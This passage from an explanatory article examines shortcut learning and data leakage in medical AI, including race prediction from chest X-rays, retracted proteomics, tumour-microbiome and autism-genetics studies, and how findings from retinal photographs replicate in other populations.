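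There is evidence that how hospitals take and process the images does matter. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) reports that, in two widely used collections, technical settings influenced models trained to predict race, partly because of biases in the original clinical data. Correcting for these differences, without using information about race, also made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), which reviews the dispute, identifies the direction of the X-ray view as a major contributor.

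But such habits may contribute to the signal without fully explaining it. A single yes-or-no habit would have to be 94 percentage points more common in one group than in the other to produce an AUROC of 0.97. Otherwise, many smaller differences would have to combine, and holding some of them constant has not removed the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, restricted their data to one model of scanner, one voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks given the full images still scored 0.99.

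This counts against those settings as the main source. It doesn't rule out other influences in the X-ray room, and the restrictions did not cover the direction of the view. A researcher explains in Stanford's *Hidden Racial Variables?* that staff in two rooms of the same hospital may position patients differently even when they use the same equipment.

Burns and colleagues also removed all shapes from the images by counting only how many pixels had each shade of grey. These counts predicted race with an AUROC of up to 0.77. As a check similar to shuffling the labels, the team randomly split patients of the same race into groups and found no significant differences in their grey levels, so the statistical test was not finding differences between any two groups. Within the single scanner model, a network using the counts to tell Black patients from all others scored 0.75 at a fixed voltage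 and 0.68 in the narrow exposure range. With both restrictions it scored 0.40, worse than guessing. These results are so erratic that it is hard to say how much of the grey-level signal comes from the settings. Even if the results were consistent, the counts could still reflect a patient's build.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *RadDiff*, concluding that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. They trained a network to predict race, selected the X-rays it classified most confidently as White or Asian, and used a system of language and image models to describe how the two groups differed. The descriptions mostly mentioned medical devices, such as the position of breathing tubes, and how normal the lungs looked. However, a difference between two groups of images isn't necessarily what the network used to separate them. The system's top answer was also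 right for only 47% of the pairs in the team's own benchmark, and because it relies on verbal descriptions, it would probably miss a faint difference spread across the whole image.

Race can be recognisable in an X-ray without a diagnostic model using it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases and tested how well its internal features predicted race. The AUROC was 0.62 on outside data, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race directly. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered it to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but made no difference on held-out images from the original hospital. But Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that, in MIT research, the diagnostic models that best predicted race, sex and age also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Retraining narrowed the gaps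 at the original hospital, but some large gaps reappeared at other hospitals.

The finding that models can predict patients' race from X-rays is well replicated, but researchers still dispute the source of the signal. The evidence supports some role for the way hospitals take and process X-rays, but nobody has shown that most of the signal comes from either this or the patients' bodies.

### Planting an artifact on purpose

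Real images rarely come with a list of their artifacts, so researchers can add an artifact themselves. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added faint noise or a small square to skin photographs and chest X-rays. The artifact correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but was equally common in both classes in the test images. A network that relies on the artifact therefore loses accuracy in the test, as the hospital-only model did at a third hospital.

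Researchers can also plant a correlation without changing any images, as Zech and colleagues did when they altered how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) did this with age. In a public collection of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs had an average age of 51.3, against 48.2 for the others. The researchers widened this gap from about 3 years to 11.2 by dropping mainly older patients without fluid and younger patients with it. Networks trained to detect the fluid in this altered set encoded age more strongly, although they never received the patients' ages. The researchers could estimate age from the networks' internal features with an average error of 9.18 years. This shows that a correlation in the data can strengthen a network's representation of a proxy, but it doesn't prove that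 the diagnosis depends on that proxy.

Adding a disease instead of a mark tests for a different kind of shortcut. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that draws signs of one disease into normal chest X-rays. Existing models often gave the edited X-rays higher scores for other diseases too. Some of these increases may be reasonable, since fluid and infection can look alike on an X-ray, so an increase alone doesn't identify an error.

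A planted artifact can also show whether a team's other checks are sensitive enough. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2022), researchers printed the word "PNEUMONIA" in the top-left corner of every abnormal X-ray. They then used TraCE, a program that looks for image changes that would alter the model's prediction. TraCE changed only that corner to make a normal X-ray count as abnormal, which showed that the model was relying on the printed word. But a printed word is about the easiest artifact to find, so a team that wants to rule out the grain of an old scanner should plant something equally faint and widespread. If its checks miss the planted grain, their finding nothing in the real images doesn't rule out the scanner.

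## Re-analysing the original data and code

Control tests can reveal that a dataset contains a clue it should not, but often cannot show how the clue got there. The cause may be one line of code or one step in the laboratory. Outsiders can sometimes trace it if they have the original data and code, as critics did for three medical models with nearly perfect scores.

### Blood proteins and ovarian cancer

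In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in the blood could identify ovarian cancer. According to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, the test detected about 100% of patients, including those with early-stage disease, and correctly cleared about 100% of women without cancer. The result attracted wide media coverage.

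The team, from a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration, used a mass spectrometer, which gives molecules an electric charge and sorts them by their ratio of mass to charge (m/z). Each blood sample produces a spectrum, a curve of signal strength at thousands of m/z values. A computer can search these values for a combination that separates patients from healthy women. The team put its spectra online and later added a second set, made from the same blood samples on a different type of chip, and a third, made from new blood samples on the second type of chip.

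In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007), Baggerly, Coombes and Morris review what they and, independently, Sorace and Zhan found in these files. In the third set, the signals at two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated every cancer sample from every control. The lightest amino acid has a mass of 75, so a signal at 2.79 can hardly come from a protein. The machine mostly records noise in this low range, and noise should not differ between sick and healthy women unless somebody processed their samples differently. The low range therefore works as a negative control, and the difference found there suggests that the samples were processed differently.

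Wei Zhu and co-workers used the second set to choose 18 m/z values, and these separated cancers from controls perfectly in the third set, which they treated as unseen data. But Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random did almost as well. At 13 of the 18 chosen values, the signal was stronger in cancer patients in one set and in healthy women in the other, which would not happen if it came from a protein that rises because of ovarian cancer.

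The posted m/z values were also wrong. They matched the default settings of the machine's software, so they were off by about 2.5% near the largest peak in the third set and 3.9% in the second. The same protein would therefore appear at different m/z values in the two sets, which makes it even less likely that the 18 values worked because of biology.

Later spectra from a more precise machine showed one way such differences can arise. The laboratory had run all the control samples before all the cancer samples, and the machine broke down towards the end. One peak was high in the healthy women and in the first half of the cancer patients, but not in the second half. The breakdown can explain this difference between the two halves, which cannot be due to cancer because both had it.

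The original team replied that it was dangerous to read much into such low m/z values, and that low-mass molecules might carry real information about cancer anyway. It also said that staff had mixed cancer and control samples at random on each chip, which would have ruled out most processing differences. By December 2004, however, the team had written on its own website that the samples in the third set "were not randomized", because it wanted to evaluate a robot. It said of the later spectra that it had planned the running order and had never claimed to randomise it.

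Even if the cancer samples were run last on purpose, nobody can tell the effect of cancer from the effect of being run last. Baggerly and colleagues call the situation indeterminate and blame the design of the experiments, not the technology. They don't rule out a protein sign of ovarian cancer in blood.

### Microbes in tumours

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, reported that most major types of cancer have their own signature of bacteria and viruses, in both the tumour and the blood. They used about 18,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection of genetic sequences from 33 types of cancer. They took the reads (short sequenced fragments of DNA) that did not match the human genome, compared them with nearly 60,000 microbial genomes, and counted the matches for each genus of microbe. They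 then adjusted the counts for differences between sequencing centres (normalisation) and trained models to recognise each cancer. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate.

One of the strange microbes was *Hepandensovirus*, the most important one for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland. Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, identified it as a shrimp virus in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). These microbes did not refute the study, but they led Gihawi, Ge and colleagues to examine the models, the counts and some of the original sequences for *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

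They found that much of the supposedly microbial DNA was human. Matching reads to the human genome misses some human reads, and in the three cancers they checked, between 1.4 and 3.3 million per sample had remained in the data. Many of the microbial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts, which often contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read that matched one of these stretches was counted as bacterial.

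Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 reads of *Streptococcus* in the bladder-cancer samples. Gihawi and colleagues counted 36 using a database of complete genomes. They then reproduced the error in one tumour, where the original count was 327,985 and they had counted 1. When they compared its leftover reads with all the *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts, about 1.43 million pairs of reads matched. Of the matching reads, 98.1% also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the matches to 10,792.

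Miscounted human DNA could distinguish one cancer from another only if the amount or kind of leftover human DNA differed between cancers. This is plausible because the Atlas had matched some samples to an older version of the human genome and others to a newer one, depending on when it processed them.

Normalisation created a more direct link to cancer type. Before this step, every sample had zero *Hepandensovirus* reads except one, which had two. Afterwards, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to identify 90% of the adrenal tumours, even though none of them contained the virus.

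Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original code. Across 32 cancers, the models detected a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the cancers, they did at least as well as the published models.

A made-up example shows how processing can turn identical zeros into values that distinguish one cancer from another. Suppose a program adds half a read to each count, because zero has no logarithm, then divides by the number of reads in the sample in millions and takes the base-2 logarithm. A zero becomes 0 in a sample with half a million reads (0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1) but −2 in a sample with two million (0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25). If one cancer's samples come from a centre that produces more reads, they will have lower values than the other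 samples even for a microbe that was never detected in any of them.

Correcting for the centre can add to the problem. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, note that the data for ten types of tumour came from a single centre, the University of North Carolina. An adjustment that shifts all of that centre's values also shifts its zeros, and the shifted zeros narrow down the type of cancer. They would not separate the ten types from one another, so this can only be part of the explanation. Gihawi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly where the normalisation went wrong.

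The original team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They stated that the normalisation program never received the cancer types. They also trained models within single sequencing centres, where no correction between centres is needed, and got equivalent AUROCs from raw and normalised counts. This is good evidence that normalisation did not create all of the signal, but the raw counts still included the misassigned human reads.

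On that point, they replied that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human sequences. But a small share of the genomes can still attract a large share of the reads, as the *Streptococcus* example suggests. Removing every genus with a contaminated genome made no clear difference to the models' performance, which is a better answer. However, the tool they used to find these genomes was not very sensitive. In the study's other, smaller database, it found 114 contaminated genomes, while their own newer method found 229.

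Finally, the researchers applied the critics' method to all the available samples and still found differences between cancers, though they could not tell tumour from normal tissue for two types of lung cancer. They also objected that the more complete human genome the critics used did not exist in 2020. That objection is a fair defence of the care they took, but it doesn't make the original counts correct.

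Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, challenged the argument about zeros. Korem also co-wrote the original team's defence. Austin and Korem used a standard transformation that divides each value by an average of the values in its sample, without using the cancer type or data from other samples. In simulated data, it turned a column of zeros into a perfect predictor because the average differed between the two groups. It also reproduced the link to cancer for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had used as examples. One of these, *Nitrospira*, was already linked to lung cancer in the raw data, although the critics had written that it was not.

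A predictive column of zeros does not by itself prove leakage, since it can reflect the overall mix of microbes in a sample. But this helps the original claim only if the measured mix is right. Austin and Korem set the contamination aside and say they have not validated the study. In *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025), Salzberg calls their argument a straw man, because the critique of the study rested on both the inflated counts and the normalisation.

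*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, after it had been cited 610 times. Retraction Watch reports that the editors found some of its conclusions "are no longer supported" and that all the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the study, still maintained that its major conclusions were true (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*). More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. One had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs, but its authors could not reproduce their results with an updated method (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*).

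The re-analyses refuted the near-perfect signatures, but some links between microbes and cancer survived. Salzberg's group later re-analysed 5,734 samples from 25 cancers and still found the papilloma virus known to cause cervical cancer and the bacterium linked to stomach cancer, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* concludes that many reported links in the Atlas are unreliable, but it also describes laboratory experiments in which the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster and spread.

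### Common genetic variants and autism

In 2021, Wang and Avillach reported that a neural network could diagnose autism from common genetic variants, small differences in DNA that many people carry. They used the Simons Simplex Collection, which holds genetic data from families affected by autism. The network correctly classified 88% of the people in its held-out test and had an AUROC of 0.955, much better than other studies had achieved.

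The paper described a standard split, with a random 80% of the people used for training and the other 20% for testing. It contained no link to the code, but Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in "Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants"*, found code in Wang's online repository that matched the published results. The code used one method of indexing to pick the people for training and a different one for testing. When Miller and colleagues ran the split 100 times, an average of 80% of the people in the test set were also in the training set.

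This overlap is expected if the training and test sets are drawn independently. If 800 of 1,000 people are in the training set, a separate random draw of 200 test subjects would include about 160 of them. The network could recognise these people instead of finding signs of autism in their genes.

After correcting the split, Miller and colleagues got an accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 0.61. The original accuracy fits this explanation. If a network had been trained on 80% of the people in the test set, and was right for 95% of them and 60% of the others, it would be right for 88% of the test set (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). Even an AUROC of 0.61 may be too high, because Miller and colleagues kept the 100 variants that the original study had selected from the same collection, and some people in the new test sets had probably influenced that selection.

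Miller and colleagues called for a retraction. The journal's publisher confirmed the errors and retracted the paper in May 2025 (JMIR Editorial Office, *Retraction*, 2025). Wang and Avillach neither agreed nor disagreed with the decision, and the corresponding author did not submit a reply to the critics' letter.

### Types of leakage and how common they are

The autism error is one of eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

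| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data | All 15 papers in a review of research on family relations |
| Joint preparation | They fill gaps or copy rare cases before splitting the data | Copies of one patient's record end up on both sides of the split |
| Joint selection of features | They choose inputs that go with the outcome in all the data, including the test set | A gene chosen partly because it fits the test patients |
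| Duplicates | The same record appears in training and testing | The autism model |
| Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the answer | Blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure |
| Leakage over time | Some training data are more recent than the test data | 11 of 58 papers in a review of software engineering |
| Related examples | Training and test examples depend on each other | Several tissue images from one patient |
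| Sampling bias | The test cases differ from those in the claim | A test for autism that leaves out borderline cases |

Deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes attempts to detect autism from brain scans. Studies that added questionnaire data reported accuracies of 95% to 100%. In a challenge with secret test data, the best entries had an AUROC (a different measure from accuracy) of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 at an outside site. Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, so a questionnaire about behaviour can contain much of the information used to make the diagnosis.

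Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 affected papers in their 2022 draft and 294 in the published version, although they had added two reviews. Their newest count is an online list of 648 papers. These totals depend on what they include. For one review of 62 radiology papers, they counted all 62 in the draft but 16 in their later list.

The totals also don't show what share of all research has leakage, because they come from reviews of particular fields and methods. On the online list, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in a neuroimaging review to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers didn't read the code. A reviewer who read only the autism paper would have missed its error, because the paper reported no overlap between the training and test sets, and the overlap could be found only in the code.

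In "Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the code behind research on predicting civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, an older method that combines the inputs in a weighted sum. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers. Twelve of them predicted civil wars, used separate test data and shared their complete data and code. Four of the 12 had leakage, and they were the only four that had reported a clear advantage for complex models.

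One of the four papers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. For example, a program might use similar cases to estimate a country's missing income for a year in which war broke out. If the program also uses the column that records wars, its estimate may be typical of countries at war, which gives the model a hint that war broke out. Two other papers had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had included proxies for war among its inputs.

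With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it raised those of the complex models more because they can fit accidental patterns more easily.

Separately, nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models, so the differences they reported could have been due to chance. One of the papers reported an AUROC of 0.85 from a test with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that its 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.95.

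### What re-analysis cannot find

Re-analysis starts from the recorded data, so it can miss an artifact from how the samples were taken or stored. Suppose a hospital freezes cancer patients' blood within an hour but leaves healthy volunteers' blood on a shelf for a day, and some proteins in the unfrozen blood break down. The spectrometer then correctly measures a difference between the groups, and every careful re-analysis will confirm it. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas* lists the collection, processing and storage of samples among the possible confounders in this kind of research. Baggerly and colleagues could detect the effect of the running order partly because the file names reflected it, but storage times leave no such trace unless somebody records them.

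Tumour samples have a similar problem with microbes from the laboratory. DNA from the air, work surfaces, chemicals and sequencing machines can get into a sample, and baker's yeast is one of the most common contaminants. Some contamination is easy to recognise afterwards. Zhu and colleagues describe a sample that seemed to contain 656,503 reads from a fungus. A real fungus would leave fragments from its whole genome, but 99.99% of the reads that matched the genome came from one stretch of 80 DNA letters, most of which was identical to artificial DNA used in sequencing.

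Yeast from a laboratory bench would leave fragments from its whole genome, just like yeast from a tumour. If a laboratory happened to process most of its kidney tumours with a contaminated batch of chemicals, a flawless re-analysis would find real yeast DNA that was more common in kidney cancer. Researchers could expose the contamination by processing blank samples alongside the tumours, or by collecting new tumours and processing them elsewhere.

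## Replicating findings from retinal photographs in other populations

An artifact that can't be found by inspecting the data files may still disappear when other teams collect new data. Researchers have used new data to test several findings from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Teams in several countries have found that models can predict a person's sex and age from these photographs. There is less evidence for heart disease, and a perfect score for detecting autism comes from a single hospital.

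### The first study

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 people. About 48,000 of them were volunteers in UK Biobank, which used one model of camera. The rest were patients of EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease with many types of camera at more than 300 clinics. The researchers then tested the networks on 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers, about 90% of them White, and 999 other EyePACS patients, 57% of them Hispanic and most of them diabetic.

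| Target | UK Biobank | EyePACS | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUROC) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error) | 3.26 years | 3.42 years | 7.06 and 8.48 years |
| Current smoking (AUROC) | 0.71 | No data | 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error) | 11.35 mmHg | No data | 14.57 mmHg |
| Serious cardiac event within five years (AUROC) | 0.70 | No data | 0.50 |

For age and blood pressure, "guessing" means giving everyone the group's average. The networks predicted other targets less well, explaining only 13% of the variation in body mass index and 9% in long-term blood sugar.

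Poplin and colleagues call the two test sets independent, but each came from a source that also supplied training data, so these were held-out tests. This overlap matters less for predicting sex than it did for detecting pneumonia, where recognising the hospital improved the network's score. The sex network scored 0.97 within each source, where recognising the source does not help. To explain that score, an artifact would have to differ between men and women within UK Biobank, where everyone was photographed with the same model of camera.

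### Sex in other populations

A group of clinicians repeated the experiment with software that builds a network without programming. They trained the network on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs, and it correctly identified the person's sex in 86.5% of later photographs from the same project (AUROC 0.93). When they tested it, without retraining, on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

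Most of that fall in accuracy came from diseased eyes. Many Moorfields patients had damage at the fovea, the small central area that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 123 of the 144 photographs without such damage (85.4%) but only 75 of the 108 with it (69.4%). So in eyes like those of the mostly healthy UK Biobank volunteers, its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. But with 144 photographs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. The Moorfields camera was also a newer model from the same manufacturer, so the test provides little evidence about other makes. Because both datasets are British and anonymous, a few people could be in both.

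Age may account for part of the gap between healthy and diseased eyes. The Moorfields patients were 64 on average, compared with 56 in the UK Biobank test set, and sex is harder to predict in older people. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, found this pattern in Singapore, where their network had an AUROC of 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people.

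The Singapore study trained a new network on local photographs, so it tested the finding that retinas reveal sex rather than whether an existing model works elsewhere. Betzler and colleagues used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults aged 40 or over. The AUROC was 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs and 0.87 for single photographs. In single photographs centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, it was 0.91 for Malay participants, 0.91 for Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants. The training set contained 4,609 examinations of Chinese participants, 4,442 of Indian participants and 4,067 of Malay participants, so a shortage of Indian participants in training can't explain their lower score.

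All of these scores come from held-out photographs taken with one model of camera. But Betzler and colleagues cite networks that predicted sex in Qatar and South Korea. The Korean study, *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, used 412,026 photographs of 155,449 people, taken with various cameras at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital.

Luck or one team's coding error can't plausibly explain results from five countries. An artifact would have to come from something that clinics in all five do differently for men and women, and nobody has proposed a convincing candidate. The evidence that the retina differs between the sexes is therefore strong, even though researchers have not settled which features of the optic disc, fovea or blood vessels differ.

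### Retinal age

Age prediction has a similar record, but a model's estimates can be much less accurate on photographs from outside groups. A team at Tohoku University in Japan trained a model on 50,595 photographs of 27,214 adults without disease. According to HealthDay (2026), its estimates were off by an average of 2.78 years on 7,288 further photographs from healthy adults. In two outside groups, the average error was 3.39 years for 135 eyes and 8.63 years for 4,992 eyes. In a Japanese-language release, Tohoku University (2026) names AlzEye, a database from Moorfields, as outside test data. Given AlzEye's size, the larger group presumably came from it.

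The Tohoku model's error of 8.63 years in the larger outside group may be no better than guessing the average age for everyone. In the EyePACS test set, that guess would have produced an error of 8.48 years. If ages in the outside group were spread about as widely, the guess would have been more accurate than the model.

The size of the average error doesn't show whether a model has lost the signal or is off by a constant amount. Suppose an unfamiliar camera's colours add nine years to every estimate. The average error would be about nine years, but the model would still rank people almost correctly by age, and subtracting nine from each estimate would fix it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need the correlation between estimated and true age, or the average of the errors with their plus and minus signs kept.

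JST, Japan's science and technology agency, notes that accuracy in this field tends to drop with different equipment or different people. One remedy is to build the model from several populations. *A cross population study of retinal aging biomarkers* (2025) used data from 34,433 healthy people in UK Biobank and three Chinese cohorts, and reached an average error of 2.79 years. One model can therefore work for both British and Chinese eyes. But the error could be larger in a new cohort, because this figure comes from the cohorts the researchers used to build and check the model.

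Doctors can ask patients their age, so researchers are more interested in the retinal age gap, the estimated age minus the true one, which might show that a person's blood vessels are ageing quickly. In a further 8,467 people, the Tohoku team found larger gaps in those with diabetes, heart disease or stroke, after adjusting for age and sex. The result for diabetes is the least surprising, because the team had also trained the model to predict long-term blood sugar.

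A constant error matters more for the gap than for age itself. If one camera adds nine years to every estimate, everyone photographed with it appears to have an old retina. If a hospital uses that camera mainly in its diabetes clinic, diabetic patients will have larger gaps even if their retinas are no different from anyone else's. Researchers therefore have to compare gaps within one type of camera or correct for differences between cameras.

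### Whether the photographs add anything about heart disease

Poplin and colleagues' network predicted serious cardiac events from retinal photographs with an AUROC of 0.70. It could also estimate age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, which all affect the risk of heart disease. A network that estimated only these would still predict cardiac events without having found any new sign of heart disease. To check for this, the researchers combined the network's score with ordinary measurements.

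| Information used | AUROC for a cardiac event within five years |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 |
| Photograph | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| The same five, plus the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE, plus the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph was a better predictor than age alone, but it added 0.01 to the five simple measurements and nothing to the calculator. It most likely works mainly as a proxy for those measurements. A small independent contribution is still possible, because only 105 people in this comparison had a cardiac event and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.04 on either side. There is also reason to expect one, because a cuff measures blood pressure at one moment, while retinal vessels may show the effects of years of high pressure.

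Later research on the retinal age gap hasn't settled the matter. The cross-population study linked larger gaps to a higher risk of death and several age-related diseases. But high blood pressure damages the vessels of the retina and also causes strokes, so such a link could exist even if the photograph gave a doctor no more information than a blood pressure reading. The Tohoku team's adjustment for age and sex doesn't rule this out. *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases* examined the gap in Nagahama, Japan, but took its diagnoses from questionnaires, which miss people who don't know they are ill.

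Some of the evidence comes from a population that had already been studied. *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk* analysed 35,304 UK Biobank volunteers with no history of stroke, and UK Biobank also supplied most of the British photographs used for the other findings.

Yesil Science's *Eye scans help predict pregnancy diabetes risk* (2026) reports a more useful comparison, in which adding retinal photographs to standard blood tests slightly improved early prediction of diabetes in pregnancy. The same comparison for heart disease would need many more events than the 105 in Poplin and colleagues' test. Tohoku University's *AI can use photo of eye to estimate retinal age* (2026) announces plans to follow more than 10,000 people for three years. That could show whether a gap between retinal age and actual age comes before heart disease, but the researchers will have to include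 measured blood pressure to find out whether the gap improves prediction beyond it.

### A perfect score for autism

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, reported an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting autism from retinal photographs. They studied 958 children and teenagers at Severance Hospital in Seoul, half with autism and half without, matched by age and sex. They put all of each participant's photographs in either the training set or the test set, which rules out the kind of overlap Miller and colleagues found in the genetic test for autism.

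Even so, a perfect score is surprising. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and many people are near the borderline. The Transmitter's *Quest for autism biomarkers faces steep statistical challenges* explains that even when people with and without autism differ on a test, the two groups' scores almost always overlap.

How Kim and colleagues collected the photographs suggests another explanation. They recruited the children with autism between April and October 2022, but took the other children's photographs from the hospital eye department's files, which dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of these older files also had panels at the top and bottom showing the child's age, sex and examination date. The researchers cropped the top and bottom 10% of the images to remove the panels, but cropping can't remove differences in sharpness, colour or file compression, which affect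 the whole picture.

The date alone probably wouldn't produce a perfect score. If the eye department's photographs were spread evenly over those 15 years, about 18 of the 479 children without autism would have had theirs taken in the same seven months as the autism group. A network that recognised only the year would confuse some of them with the autism group. But if the research project and the eye department used different cameras, or saved their files differently, the network could separate the two groups completely. A single hospital can change its equipment several times in 15 years and use more than one camera at a time, so using one hospital may not have controlled for differences in photography, as Kim and colleagues argue it did.

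The researchers used a heat map to rank areas of the image by importance, blacked out the least important ones, and tested the network on what remained. The AUROC was still 1.00 when only the 10% of the image around the optic disc was left. They conclude that the disc is crucial for recognising autism. The result fits a camera artifact equally well, since in chest X-rays most individual regions were enough to identify the hospital. A more informative test would keep 10% of the image far from the disc. If the AUROC stayed at 1.00, the disc could not be the explanation.

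The severity scores also suggest that the perfect score for detecting autism may have depended on the date and source of the files. When Kim and colleagues tried to separate severe from milder autism, all the children came from the 2022 recruitment, so the model could no longer use those differences to tell the groups apart. The AUROC was 0.74 with one standard measure of severity and 0.44, worse than guessing, with another. Severity may be harder to detect than autism itself, so these scores don't prove that the perfect score was false.

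The same thing happened with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Several of the same researchers reported AUROCs of up to 0.969 for it (Choi, Hong and colleagues, in *Retinal fundus imaging as biomarker for ADHD using machine learning*). They too recruited the affected children between April and October 2022. The ADHD Evidence Project points out in a critique, *The Retina as a Mirror* (2026), that the comparison photographs dated from 2007 to 2024, and that the AUROC was only 0.63 for telling ADHD from autism. If both of those groups came from the 2022 recruitment, the high score disappeared when the groups no longer differed in date.

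The critique concludes that the model probably learned to tell old cameras from new ones, but it doesn't test this. It also objects that the comparison children were patients at an eye clinic. Severe short-sightedness stretches the retina, so a model could partly detect which children had eye problems. The autism study excluded children with diseases that affect the retina, but its comparison group came from an eye department too.

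Other research on the retina is mixed. *Retinal Microvascular Features Assessed by Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography* measured the retina's small vessels directly in 50 people with ADHD and 50 without. It found no significant differences after adjusting for age, sex and eye length and correcting for multiple comparisons. A study of that size could miss a small difference, but could hardly miss one large enough to give an AUROC of 0.97 through those measurements. For autism, some difference in the retina is plausible. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Groundbreaking study highlights potential retinal marker that could identify sensory traits* (2025) describes a link between altered retinal function and difficulty seeing motion. *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and much smaller study in Hong Kong, also detected autism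 from retinal photographs, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91.

There is therefore strong reason to suspect a camera artifact in the autism study, but nobody has demonstrated one. The team could test for it with photographs it already has, by training the same network to tell recent photographs in the eye department's files from older ones, using only children without autism. A high score would show that the network can detect when or how a photograph was taken. The best test would be to photograph new children with and without autism in the same weeks, on the same camera, and run the existing model on those photographs.

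### What a drop in external validation means

If the autism model scored 0.60 on those new children, most readers would reasonably conclude that the original result was an artifact, because the new test would remove the suspected artifact and change little else. But most external validations change many things at once, and several of those changes can lower the score of a model that has found a real pattern.

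| What differs at the new site | Why a real pattern can score lower | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, sharpness or field of view changes | Photograph the same people with both cameras |
| Population | People are more alike, or another disease hides the feature | Compare people of similar age and health at both sites |
| Labels | The records contain more errors or define the disease differently | Have the same doctors re-diagnose a sample from each site |
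| Cut-off | All scores move up or down | Compare AUROCs, or reset the cut-off with some local patients |

How well a variable predicts an outcome can depend heavily on the population. Age predicts heart attacks well among people between 40 and 80 but is almost useless among people between 60 and 62, even though its link to heart disease is equally real in both groups.

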